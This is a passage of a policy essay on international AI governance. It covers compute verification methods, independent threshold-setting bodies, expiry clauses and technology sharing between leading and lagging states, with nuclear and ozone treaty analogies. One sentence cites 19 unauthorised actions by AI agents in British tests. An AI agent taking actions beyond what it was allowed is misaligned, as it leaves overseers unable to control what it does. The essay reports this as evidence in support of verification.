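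Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue from China's example that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. If they are right, the United States could adopt a similar review without losing much of its lead. A protectionist government could do the same, so adopting the review would be only a weak signal of sincere safety motives. Refusing it would be harder to explain, because a government that feared dangerous AI would be turning down a precaution that barely reduced its lead.

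### What an inspector would check

Most existing rules depend heavily on companies' own reports. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, notes that the EU, the United States and China all use self-reporting, and warns that this does not replace outside checks. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 American and Chinese officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would help in a crisis, but each government could choose not to report its own incidents.

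Some Chinese experts also want stronger evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, points to 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in British tests.

"Safe AI" is too vague for an inspector to check, so governments first have to turn it into specific claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims a company could make: that a data centre runs finished models but does not train new ones, that it runs a particular model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. Amodo builds tools for such checks, so it has an interest in presenting them as feasible.

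In November, American and Chinese researchers set out three complementary ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). They caution that the methods vary in maturity.

Auditors can interview staff, read records and watch how a laboratory tests a model, and legal protection for whistleblowers makes it riskier for managers to lie. Governments could begin this kind of oversight soon because it needs no new hardware. But auditors can miss things, and those who see a lot of a laboratory's work can also steal from it.

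Proof-based methods let an outsider check a result without seeing all the information behind it. A laboratory could run an agreed test on a secret model and give inspectors the score, with mathematical proof that it had used the right test and model. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, has suggested that the United States and China could use such cryptographic methods to verify a treaty without revealing their secrets.

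Infrastructure-based checks use chips and data centres. Engineers could build security features into the chips or attach separate monitoring devices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines special hardware in each country's data centres with a shared data centre that both sides have verified. The shared centre would analyse the evidence without revealing private data to either side.

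*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such a system might work. Devices on the network cables record evidence of what the chips are doing, and the laboratory commits to that record so that the evidence cannot be changed later. Inspectors then pick random samples from the record. A computer with no outside connection examines the samples, for example by repeating the calculations to see whether they match what the laboratory declared.

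Random sampling can work well even if inspectors check only a small part of the record. Suppose a laboratory secretly uses 1 per cent of a data centre's work for forbidden training. If each sample that contains such work exposes it, 300 random samples will catch the laboratory with a probability of

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 per cent

If it cheats with only 0.1 per cent of the work, inspectors checking the same 300 samples will catch it about 26 per cent of the time, and they would need about 3,000 samples to reach 95 per cent. But they do not need to find every tiny violation to enforce a limit on large training runs, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power.

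The calculation does not cover data centres that inspectors do not know about. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists proving a negative among the main challenges of verification. A country can show what happened in one building much more easily than it can show that it has no undisclosed data centres. Foreign governments would therefore still need intelligence on chip purchases, construction and electricity use.

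Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat its checks. These projects are much smaller than a frontier data centre. In August IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the government and industry work together to build a fully verifiable data centre.

IFP's report also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. A protectionist government could follow both recommendations, since it would want good tools for inspecting China. Letting Chinese inspectors use those tools in an American data centre would be stronger evidence of sincere safety motives than paying to develop them.

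### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, an American company, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team could come from an organisation that tests AI systems, such as METR. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The promise was part of a wider plan to slow AI development.

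Access during training would be a real improvement on testing just before release, because evaluators could see shortcuts that are not visible in the finished model. Outsiders would also learn about Anthropic's methods and could embarrass the company, while its competitors had made no such promise. Anthropic's commitment despite these disadvantages is some evidence that it takes safety seriously.

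Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access is not evidence of the American government's motives, because the government did not make the promise and would lose nothing if Anthropic broke it. The evaluators would cover only one company, and foreign governments would have no right to choose them or read their findings. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic could end its evaluators' access at any time.

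Amodei also says that coordinated slowing would not require the United States to give up its lead. That may help him persuade American politicians, but it gives other countries no sign that Washington would accept a smaller lead for safety.

He has asked governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. If Congress required it, every leading American laboratory would have to accept outside scrutiny, and the government would be placing a burden on its own industry. Sceptical states would learn even more if the law let an international team join the evaluators and prevented companies from dismissing them.

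### Secrecy

Inspectors could help a rival steal frontier models. The owner of a copied model would lose part of its lead, and the copy might give dangerous capabilities to a government or group that took fewer precautions. A sincere state would therefore want to protect its models too, so a state's refusal to give foreign inspectors unlimited access is weak evidence of its motives.

Nuclear inspections raised a milder version of this problem. Japanese companies worried that inspectors would engage in industrial espionage. The American agreement with the IAEA limited the agency to requesting the minimum information it needed. If the United States considered a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors had to study it on American premises and could not take it away. Under similar rules for AI laboratories, inspectors could examine records in a secure room and leave with only the answer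 to an agreed question, such as whether a training run had stayed below the limit.

Better technology for private checks will make secrecy a weaker excuse for refusing inspections. A state that refuses to let foreigners copy its models is protecting itself, but if it also refuses a reliable check that reveals only whether it kept to the limit, sceptics have good reason to suspect that it wants to break it. Today's methods are too new to justify that suspicion in every case, but a state could help test them in one of its own data centres.

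### Military exemptions

A broad military exemption would make domestic limits much less convincing. Johnson could separate most civilian nuclear plants from weapons work, but one AI training run can produce a model for both a bank and an army. If the government alone decides what counts as national security, it could exempt its best laboratory by calling it a military project.

Even a fairly small exemption can spoil the signal. In the earlier example, a protectionist state refused a cap because it would lose an advantage worth 40 and gain cooperation worth only 30. If an exemption preserved a quarter of that advantage, the loss would fall to 30 and the state would break even by accepting, while any larger exemption would leave it better off.

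Governments are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices to face severe political obstacles. A more promising compromise would limit every large training run, including military ones, but not cover how the armed forces use the finished model. The armed forces could keep their plans and weapons secret, and the leading state could not use them to justify training a more powerful model than anyone else.

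### Equal caps for unequal countries

A freeze on total computing power would treat both leading states equally but preserve the American advantage. A limit on the size of each training run would be fairer. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, and neither may use more than 10 in one run. Both could train a model of the largest permitted size, but the United States could do seven such runs at once and China only one. American companies could still try more ideas and serve more customers, but they could not use the country's extra computing power to train a larger model than China could.

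A protectionist would find that loss hard to accept, as long as the limit was low enough to affect the next American models. A sincere state could accept the loss more easily, because it would keep much of its commercial advantage while slowing the development it considered most dangerous. Countries with less than 10 units would gain little from the equal limit, since they could not reach it. Inspections of the leader's facilities would not settle their complaint about unequal access to the technology, just as they would not have for India and Brazil in 1968.

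## Independent thresholds and limits that expire

An equal limit on training runs slows a leading state only if it is low enough to restrict that state's own runs and stays in force. A state that controls both the level and the duration can announce a limit without slowing itself down. It could give up that control by letting an independent body set the threshold and by accepting a date on which its restrictions on others end.

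### Where a self-interested state would draw the line

Suppose the leading state's laboratories plan to train their next models with 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while its rival can manage 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A ban on runs above 10<sup>27</sup> would not constrain the leader for now, though it could present the ban as a global cap. A licence requirement for new models above 10<sup>26</sup> would apply to the rival's next model, and the leader's officials would decide who got licences. If the rule exempted models already on sale, the leader could keep selling its own.

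What a limit measures also matters. If the leader's training methods are three times as efficient as its rival's, the rival would need 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match a model the leader trains with 10<sup>26</sup>. A limit on training also does not cover the computing power that finished models use to answer questions, and the country with the most chips has the most computing power for this.

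A protectionist state cannot predict the limit it will face if outsiders set it. In the earlier example, a cap reduced the leading state's advantage by 40, other states' cooperation was worth 30, and a sincere state valued the added safety at 25. Now suppose the leader thinks an independent body is equally likely to choose a harmless cap or a strict one that would reduce its advantage by 80 and give a sincere state safety worth 50. The averages are the same as before, so a sincere state still expects to gain 15 and a protectionist state to lose 10.

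With a veto, however, the protectionist could welcome the body, block the strict cap and keep the 30. Other states could then withdraw their cooperation, but only if they knew what the experts had recommended. The body should therefore at least publish its advice before any government can reject it.

### The European Union's line

The EU AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold in force. Its testing and reporting duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes this of any such model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the European Commission can also give the same designation to an equally capable model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

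The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, it first has to consult experts chosen by each member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, but a single government cannot block a change. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

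The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of risk. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

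A scientific argument and a commercial one thus supported the same revision. Risse points out in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so the EU gives up relatively little by adopting strict rules. If two European governments still lobbied for a threshold that suited their companies, Washington and Beijing would have much stronger reasons to do so.

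### Kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA bases its thresholds on physics. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency uses these figures to plan its inspections, and they are the same for every country. They do not cap what a country may own, and they do not apply to the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers.

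The figures have stayed the same for decades, although critics think they are too high. The US Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb. In 1995 analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that an advanced state could make a small bomb with about 1 kilogram. Lower figures would require more inspections and a larger budget, so governments have a reason to keep the current ones even if the physics supports lowering them.

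The amount of computation needed for a dangerous AI model keeps changing, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is no more dangerous now than it was in 1970. An AI threshold therefore needs a procedure for revising it as well as a good starting figure.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol has such a procedure because its negotiators expected the science of the ozone layer to develop. At least every four years, panels of experts report to the member governments on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Governments nominate many of the experts, and some experts work in industry, but panel members serve in a personal capacity.

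Governments decide whether to adjust the cuts, with advice from the panels. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new cuts bind every member about six months later, even those that voted against them. Adjustments can cover only chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

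Governments soon used the procedure to tighten the limits. In 1987 they had agreed to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, after the panels' first reports, they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

The United States therefore joined a treaty under which other countries could tighten its limits without its consent, though it could leave with a year's notice. In practice, governments have made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large producer would obey one it opposed. Strict cuts were also easier to accept because American chemical companies could earn money from substitutes, but AI companies have no comparable substitute for a more powerful model.

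Voting by groups would be harder to arrange for AI. If the United States and China were the only members of a group of leading states, a majority of that group would have to include both, so each would have a veto. A two-thirds majority of all members would avoid this, but neither country is likely to let states without frontier laboratories set limits for it. A compromise would let governments reject the experts' threshold only by a large majority, so a leading state would need support from many other countries to reject it.

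### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to train equally capable models. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate that would halve the computation needed every two months.

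Suppose it now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that could cause a catastrophe, and governments ban all runs above 10<sup>25</sup> to leave a tenfold margin. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the margin will last for

log 10 / log *g* years

| Fall in computation needed each year | How long the tenfold margin lasts | Threshold that would restore the margin after three years |
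|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a developer could legally train the dangerous model after a year. Governments would have to divide the threshold by ten every year to prevent this. After three years, the threshold would be 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly what ten Nvidia H100 chips can do in a month. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train dangerous models, and that limits on computing power would become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough. He argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

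A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations that help more in larger training runs. If runs stopped growing, such innovations would bring smaller gains. Epoch AI calculates from these results that efficiency improves about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At that rate, the tenfold margin would last almost three years. But the experiments used far smaller runs and left out gains from better data.

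A fixed threshold also becomes too broad, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Companies can reasonably ask for a higher threshold because ordinary models now cross it, and safety researchers for a lower one because dangerous models may soon fall below it.

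A leading state's support for "updating" a threshold is weak evidence of its motives, because the state can pick whichever argument suits its laboratories. Accepting an independent decision to lower the threshold when its own next model was about to exceed it would be stronger evidence.

### Who could set the threshold

The UN already has an expert panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members for three years, on the secretary-general's recommendation. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications.

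The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it doubted the independence of the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

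The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report. It cannot set a threshold or test a model, and governments can ignore its findings. Desmarais (2026) reports that China voted for it. China gave up little by doing so, because the panel has no power over Chinese laboratories. The American vote is somewhat more informative, because the United States rejected a panel that could only advise. But its stated reason was sovereignty, and a government that feared AI could also distrust the UN.

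National AI institutes have more technical skill. Several governments have created institutes to test frontier models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed giving the institutes a central role in international standards for frontier AI. But each government pays for its own institute and can replace its leaders or change its orders. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. China was not among the network's founders, and Kenya was the only African member, so few sceptical states would have a say.

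In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a third proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. The body would count a model as frontier-class if it scored highly enough on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly. A capable model would therefore still count even if better algorithms let its developer train it with too little compute to reach a compute threshold.

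Companies would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, American and foreign models alike would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could deploy them in the United States. But benchmarks can classify a model only after developers have trained it, so the body would not by itself limit training. Hassabis suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

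Industry would provide most of the funding. Hassabis wants the board to include independent experts and open-source developers, and *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) also lists government and industry representatives and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The federal government would have final authority, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does over FINRA.

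In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy specialists compared the plan's industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose bonds they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by giving public members more seats than industry, but the specialists wanted stronger protection. They proposed that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while AI companies could fund shared testing tools.

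They also expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American body as the judge of international standards. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, China wanted a global organisation open to all countries. The article also questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market.

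Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block releases from its first day, while OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum similar to the IAEA. An agency under the president's control would be a poor source of independent thresholds. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

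Hassabis hoped to have his proposed standards body running by the end of the year, but the government did not create it. A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies now plan to launch their own authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, but the companies have not said how it would enforce those standards.

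| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation | Mainly UN member states | Any government can ignore its advice |
| Network of national institutes | Each government | Each government | Each government, for its own institute |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled; the board would include independent experts | Mostly AI companies | The US government |
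| The companies' own authority | The companies | Probably the companies | The companies, unless they bind themselves |

None of these bodies is yet both able to test models and independent of the leading states. National institutes could run the tests while a panel that no single government appoints recommends the threshold. Washington would give up real control if it agreed to apply that panel's threshold to American laboratories. Creating Hassabis's body would show that Washington was willing to regulate its own industry, but Washington would still decide how strictly.

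### What an expiry date changes

A sunset clause determines whether a limit survives when neither its supporters nor its opponents can win a vote. Suppose 100 countries belong to an agreement that requires a two-thirds majority for any decision, and 55 want to keep a limit while 45 want to end it. Neither side has the 67 votes needed to renew or repeal the limit, so it stays if it is permanent and ends if it has a sunset clause. The clause shifts the burden of proof to the limit's supporters, who have to persuade others that the danger remains.

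By contrast, when the EU's lawmakers gave the Commission the power to change the EU's AI threshold, they put the burden of persuasion on those who want that power to end. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. The Commission has to report on how it has used the power, which gives critics a regular occasion to object.

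If other states control the renewal, a sincere leader and a protectionist will expect very different results. Suppose a limit lasts two years at a time. A sincere leader puts the chance of each renewal at 90 per cent, and a protectionist that knows its safety argument is weak puts it at 30 per cent. With a constant chance *p* of renewal, the limit will last on average

2 / (1 − *p*) years

The sincere leader therefore expects 20 years of protection, while the protectionist expects slightly less than three. This works less well if the protectionist can buy votes or threaten the voters, or if it also believes the danger is real.

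The effect of an end date also depends on whom the limit restrains. A protectionist leader could lose its lead when its chip export controls expire, but it would benefit when a cap on its own laboratories does. Sceptical states should therefore be wary of a leader that proposes short limits for itself and long ones for others. They could ask for a rule that ends restrictions on foreigners whenever the matching restrictions at home lapse. The AI Overwatch Act before Congress has no such rule, and it would ban chip sales to China for at least 18 months, with no end date.

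### The NPT's 25 years

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a non-proliferation treaty with no end date. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever, and the final text set a term of 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference met in New York in April 1995, the nuclear powers wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries preferred renewable 25-year terms, which would have led to another decision in 2020. Canada won the support of more than 100 countries, a majority, for indefinite extension. But the minority still had leverage, because a divided vote would have weakened the treaty.

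On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In the accompanying texts, the non-nuclear states obtained:

- a target date of 1996 for a treaty banning nuclear tests
- a call for immediate talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons
- a commitment to "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals
- a stronger system of reviews every five years
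- a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Breaking these promises carried no penalty, and the extension did not depend on whether they were kept. The texts also called for "utmost restraint" on nuclear testing, but China tested a weapon four days later and France announced in June that it would resume tests. Governments completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Talks on weapons material made almost no progress. The United States and Russia have dismantled thousands of warheads since 1995, though both still have large arsenals.

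Many non-nuclear states came to feel that the nuclear powers had not kept their side of the bargain. The Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of countries outside the Cold War alliances, has repeatedly said that the extension gave nobody a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Egypt regarded the Middle East resolution as part of the deal that secured the extension, and it walked out of a treaty meeting in 2013 because a promised conference on the subject had not taken place. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

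Many of these countries still had a reason to support the extension, because it also made their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons permanent. But sceptical states keep their leverage only while another deadline lies ahead. If the treaty's members had extended it for ten years at a time, the nuclear powers would have had to defend their disarmament record in 2005 and again in 2015. States that accept an AI limit for a few years could likewise make each renewal depend on whether the leader has kept its earlier promises.

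### The Iran deal's dates

The 2015 nuclear deal used expiry dates to make unusually strict limits acceptable to the country under them. Iran promised permanently not to seek nuclear weapons, but most of the specific restrictions were temporary:

- Iran would limit its number of working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 10 years.
- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, for 15 years.
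- Inspectors would monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25.

After that, other countries would treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. Because the limits had end dates, Iran was assured that its inferior status would end. Inspections would last longer than the production limits, so outsiders could still watch for a bomb programme after those limits expired.

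Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal said that Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about 13 years, Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. Donald Trump cited the expiry dates when he withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Because the deal broke down long before the main limits were due to end, nobody can know whether Iran would have waited and then built a bomb. The deal's history does show that an expiry date can weaken support for a limit in the country that demanded it.

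An expiry date clearly affected what governments did about UN sanctions on Iran. The right to bring the sanctions back automatically was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August, and the sanctions returned a month later. If they had waited much longer, they would have lost the option.

### When the danger grows while the limit runs out

Waiting for a limit to expire could bring gains faster in AI. Suppose a cap holds every training run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations for three years. Meanwhile, training methods become twice as efficient each year, making them eight times as efficient by the end, and a company collects enough chips for a run ten times larger. When the cap ends, the company's first run could match what a run 80 times the cap would have achieved at the start. Governments could prevent such a jump by raising the cap in steps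 instead of removing it all at once.

A lapse could also do lasting harm. If a limit expired in January and governments renewed it in June, a company might train a dangerous model in between. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

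A sincere state might therefore reject an automatic end date for its restrictions. Refusing any scheduled review would cast much more doubt on its sincerity, since a review could confirm the danger and leave the restrictions in place.

### Three ways to end a limit

| Design | What happens if governments cannot agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The limit ends | The danger may have grown |
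| Renewal by vote | The limit ends, unless the rules provide a temporary extension | Governments may trade or coerce votes |
| Expiry tied to a safety test | The limit stays until AI systems pass | Whoever writes the test can make it impossible to pass |

A fixed expiry date gives sceptical states the clearest promise, but legislators can postpone even a date written into law. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* records. A leading state could delay the end of its export controls in the same way. A treaty that it could not amend alone would bind it more firmly to the date.

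Renewal by vote lets governments take new evidence into account, but it also lets a powerful state win votes by offering chips or threatening tariffs. A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce.

A safety test ties the limit to its stated purpose. Governments might agree to lift a cap once independent evaluators had shown that developers could reliably keep more powerful systems under human control. But specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations warn that there is no settled science for assessing frontier AI, and that benchmarks soon become too easy to be informative. A protectionist could therefore make a temporary limit permanent by demanding a level of proof that nobody knows how to provide, while a company eager to resume training would press for a test that its models already pass.

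A combined design would reduce these weaknesses. The limit could end after two years unless an independent panel reported that the danger remained and a majority of the states without frontier laboratories voted to renew it. If the panel or the voters needed more time, the limit could continue for six months, but only once. A sincere leading state could still lose the vote despite good evidence, but a protectionist one would be much more likely to lose because it would need the consent of the countries it wanted to hold back.

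## Sharing technology and benefits

Countries behind the frontier would give something up by accepting even a fair limit with an expiry date. A leading state could compensate them by sharing AI technology or the income from it. But sharing only what is safest to share, such as paid access to a finished model, is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a state seeking dominance would also be happy to sell it.

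### What a leading state could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three approaches. A leading state can share the resources for developing AI (such as computing power, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Users can reach a finished system through an app, through a programming interface (API) that charges for each use, or by downloading its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

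The table starts with the options that would cost a protectionist state least.

| What the leader shares | What a state seeking dominance would lose | How far it spreads danger | Whether the leader can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access to finished models | Almost nothing; it gains customers and leverage | Little, if the supplier watches for misuse | At any time |
| Rented computing power | Little | Some, though the supplier can look for large training runs | At any time |
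| AI income | Money, but little of its lead | Little directly | It can stop future payments |
| Chips in the recipient's own data centres | Some of its lead and much of its leverage | More, unless inspectors can monitor the chips | Only with difficulty |
| Weights of a frontier model | Much of its lead, until its next model | A great deal, because users can remove the safeguards | Never |
| Know-how for training frontier models | Most of its lead over countries that have chips | A great deal, over many years | Never |

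The leader gives up little by selling metered access, because this is ordinary business. The supplier can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Lower prices would still help poor users a lot. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide. A year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues point out that companies such as Netflix and Microsoft vary their prices by country because it is profitable.

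Money is more flexible, but governments often fail to deliver it. In 2023 only 5 of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a similar cap on investors' returns, but by early 2025 it reportedly planned to abandon the cap to attract investors. An international fund that owned shares in AI companies might last longer, since a government can skip a payment more easily than it can confiscate shares.

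Sharing training resources does the most to make a country independent, but also the most to turn it into a competitor. The country needs several of these resources together, because chips are of limited use without engineers. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, so the poorest countries may gain more at first from networks and electricity. A leading state could pay for these without endangering anyone or giving up any of its lead.

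Sharing can also make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which a lagging state receives AI technology, sees a better chance of winning and enters a race it would otherwise have avoided.

### When the sincere state is the one that refuses

A leading state accepts a self-binding measure if the cooperation and safety it gains are together worth more than the advantage it loses. Limiting its own laboratories improves safety, but giving away dangerous technology can reduce it.

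Suppose a state that gives away a model's weights would gain cooperation worth 30 and lose an advantage worth 20. A sincere state also expects someone to use the weights to help cause a disaster, and counts this as a loss of 15. A protectionist state ignores that danger.

- The protectionist gains 30 − 20 = 10, so it shares the weights.
- The sincere state would lose 5, because 30 − 15 − 20 = −5, so it refuses.

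A sceptic who took a gift of technology as proof of sincerity would trust the wrong government, because a sincere state has more reason than a protectionist one to refuse to share it. In practice, a protectionist state would also have some fear of a disaster, which would narrow this difference but not eliminate it.

The result changes if recipients agree to safety rules in return. Suppose the leader shares more, giving up 40, under controls that reduce the danger to 5. If a sincere leader values the recipients' safety rules at 25, S is now 25 − 5 = 20. The sincere state gains 30 + 20 − 40 = 10 and accepts, while the protectionist gets 30 − 40 = −10 and refuses. Sharing can therefore reveal a safety motive when the leader receives safer behaviour in return and gives up more than a protectionist would be willing to.

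A leading state could also give up its power to cut off recipients' access. A protectionist state would value that power, and giving it up would not make weapons easier to build. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could create the need for its own generosity by restricting technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offering to ease the restriction in return for concessions.

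Shared control would make it harder for a leading state to use access to AI as a means of pressure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market served badly. Such a body could run a leading model in its own data centre, so that people in Kenya or Bolivia could use it but not copy it. If only the body could end the service, the United States could no longer threaten to cut it off, and the weights would not have to be released. The United States would also have to promise new versions, because an old model soon loses its value.

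### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, combined sharing with restraint in a plan for the United States and its democratic allies, which together control most of the supply chain for AI chips. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the global South.
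- They would keep advanced chips and dangerous models from states that stayed outside.

Most states that accepted the rules could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. Recipients would help design the plan from the start and could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash.

The commitment to regulate at home would reveal the most about American motives. A protectionist government could also sell subsidised models to members and deny chips to everyone else, since this would gain customers and hold back rivals, but it would want weak rules for its own laboratories. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient towards their leading companies for the sake of national security.

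A recipient country could also cheat by joining, collecting chips and model weights, then leaving and using them as it liked. O'Keefe therefore wants sharing that strengthens recipients without letting them leave with dangerous assets.

Delivering technology in instalments would partly meet this need. Suppose a member receives 10 units of computing power a year, and its chips lose half their usefulness each year as newer ones appear. It will eventually have the equivalent of about 20 new units. If it leaves and deliveries stop, it will have 10 after one year and 2.5 after three, which gives it a reason to stay. Instalments would not work for model weights, because one copy of a dangerous model might be enough to do harm.

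Instalments also let the leader pressure recipients, because it can stop the next delivery. A treaty could allow the leader to stop deliveries only after an independent body had found that the recipient broke the rules. This would still protect the leader against cheating, but would prevent it from using deliveries to pressure recipients that comply.

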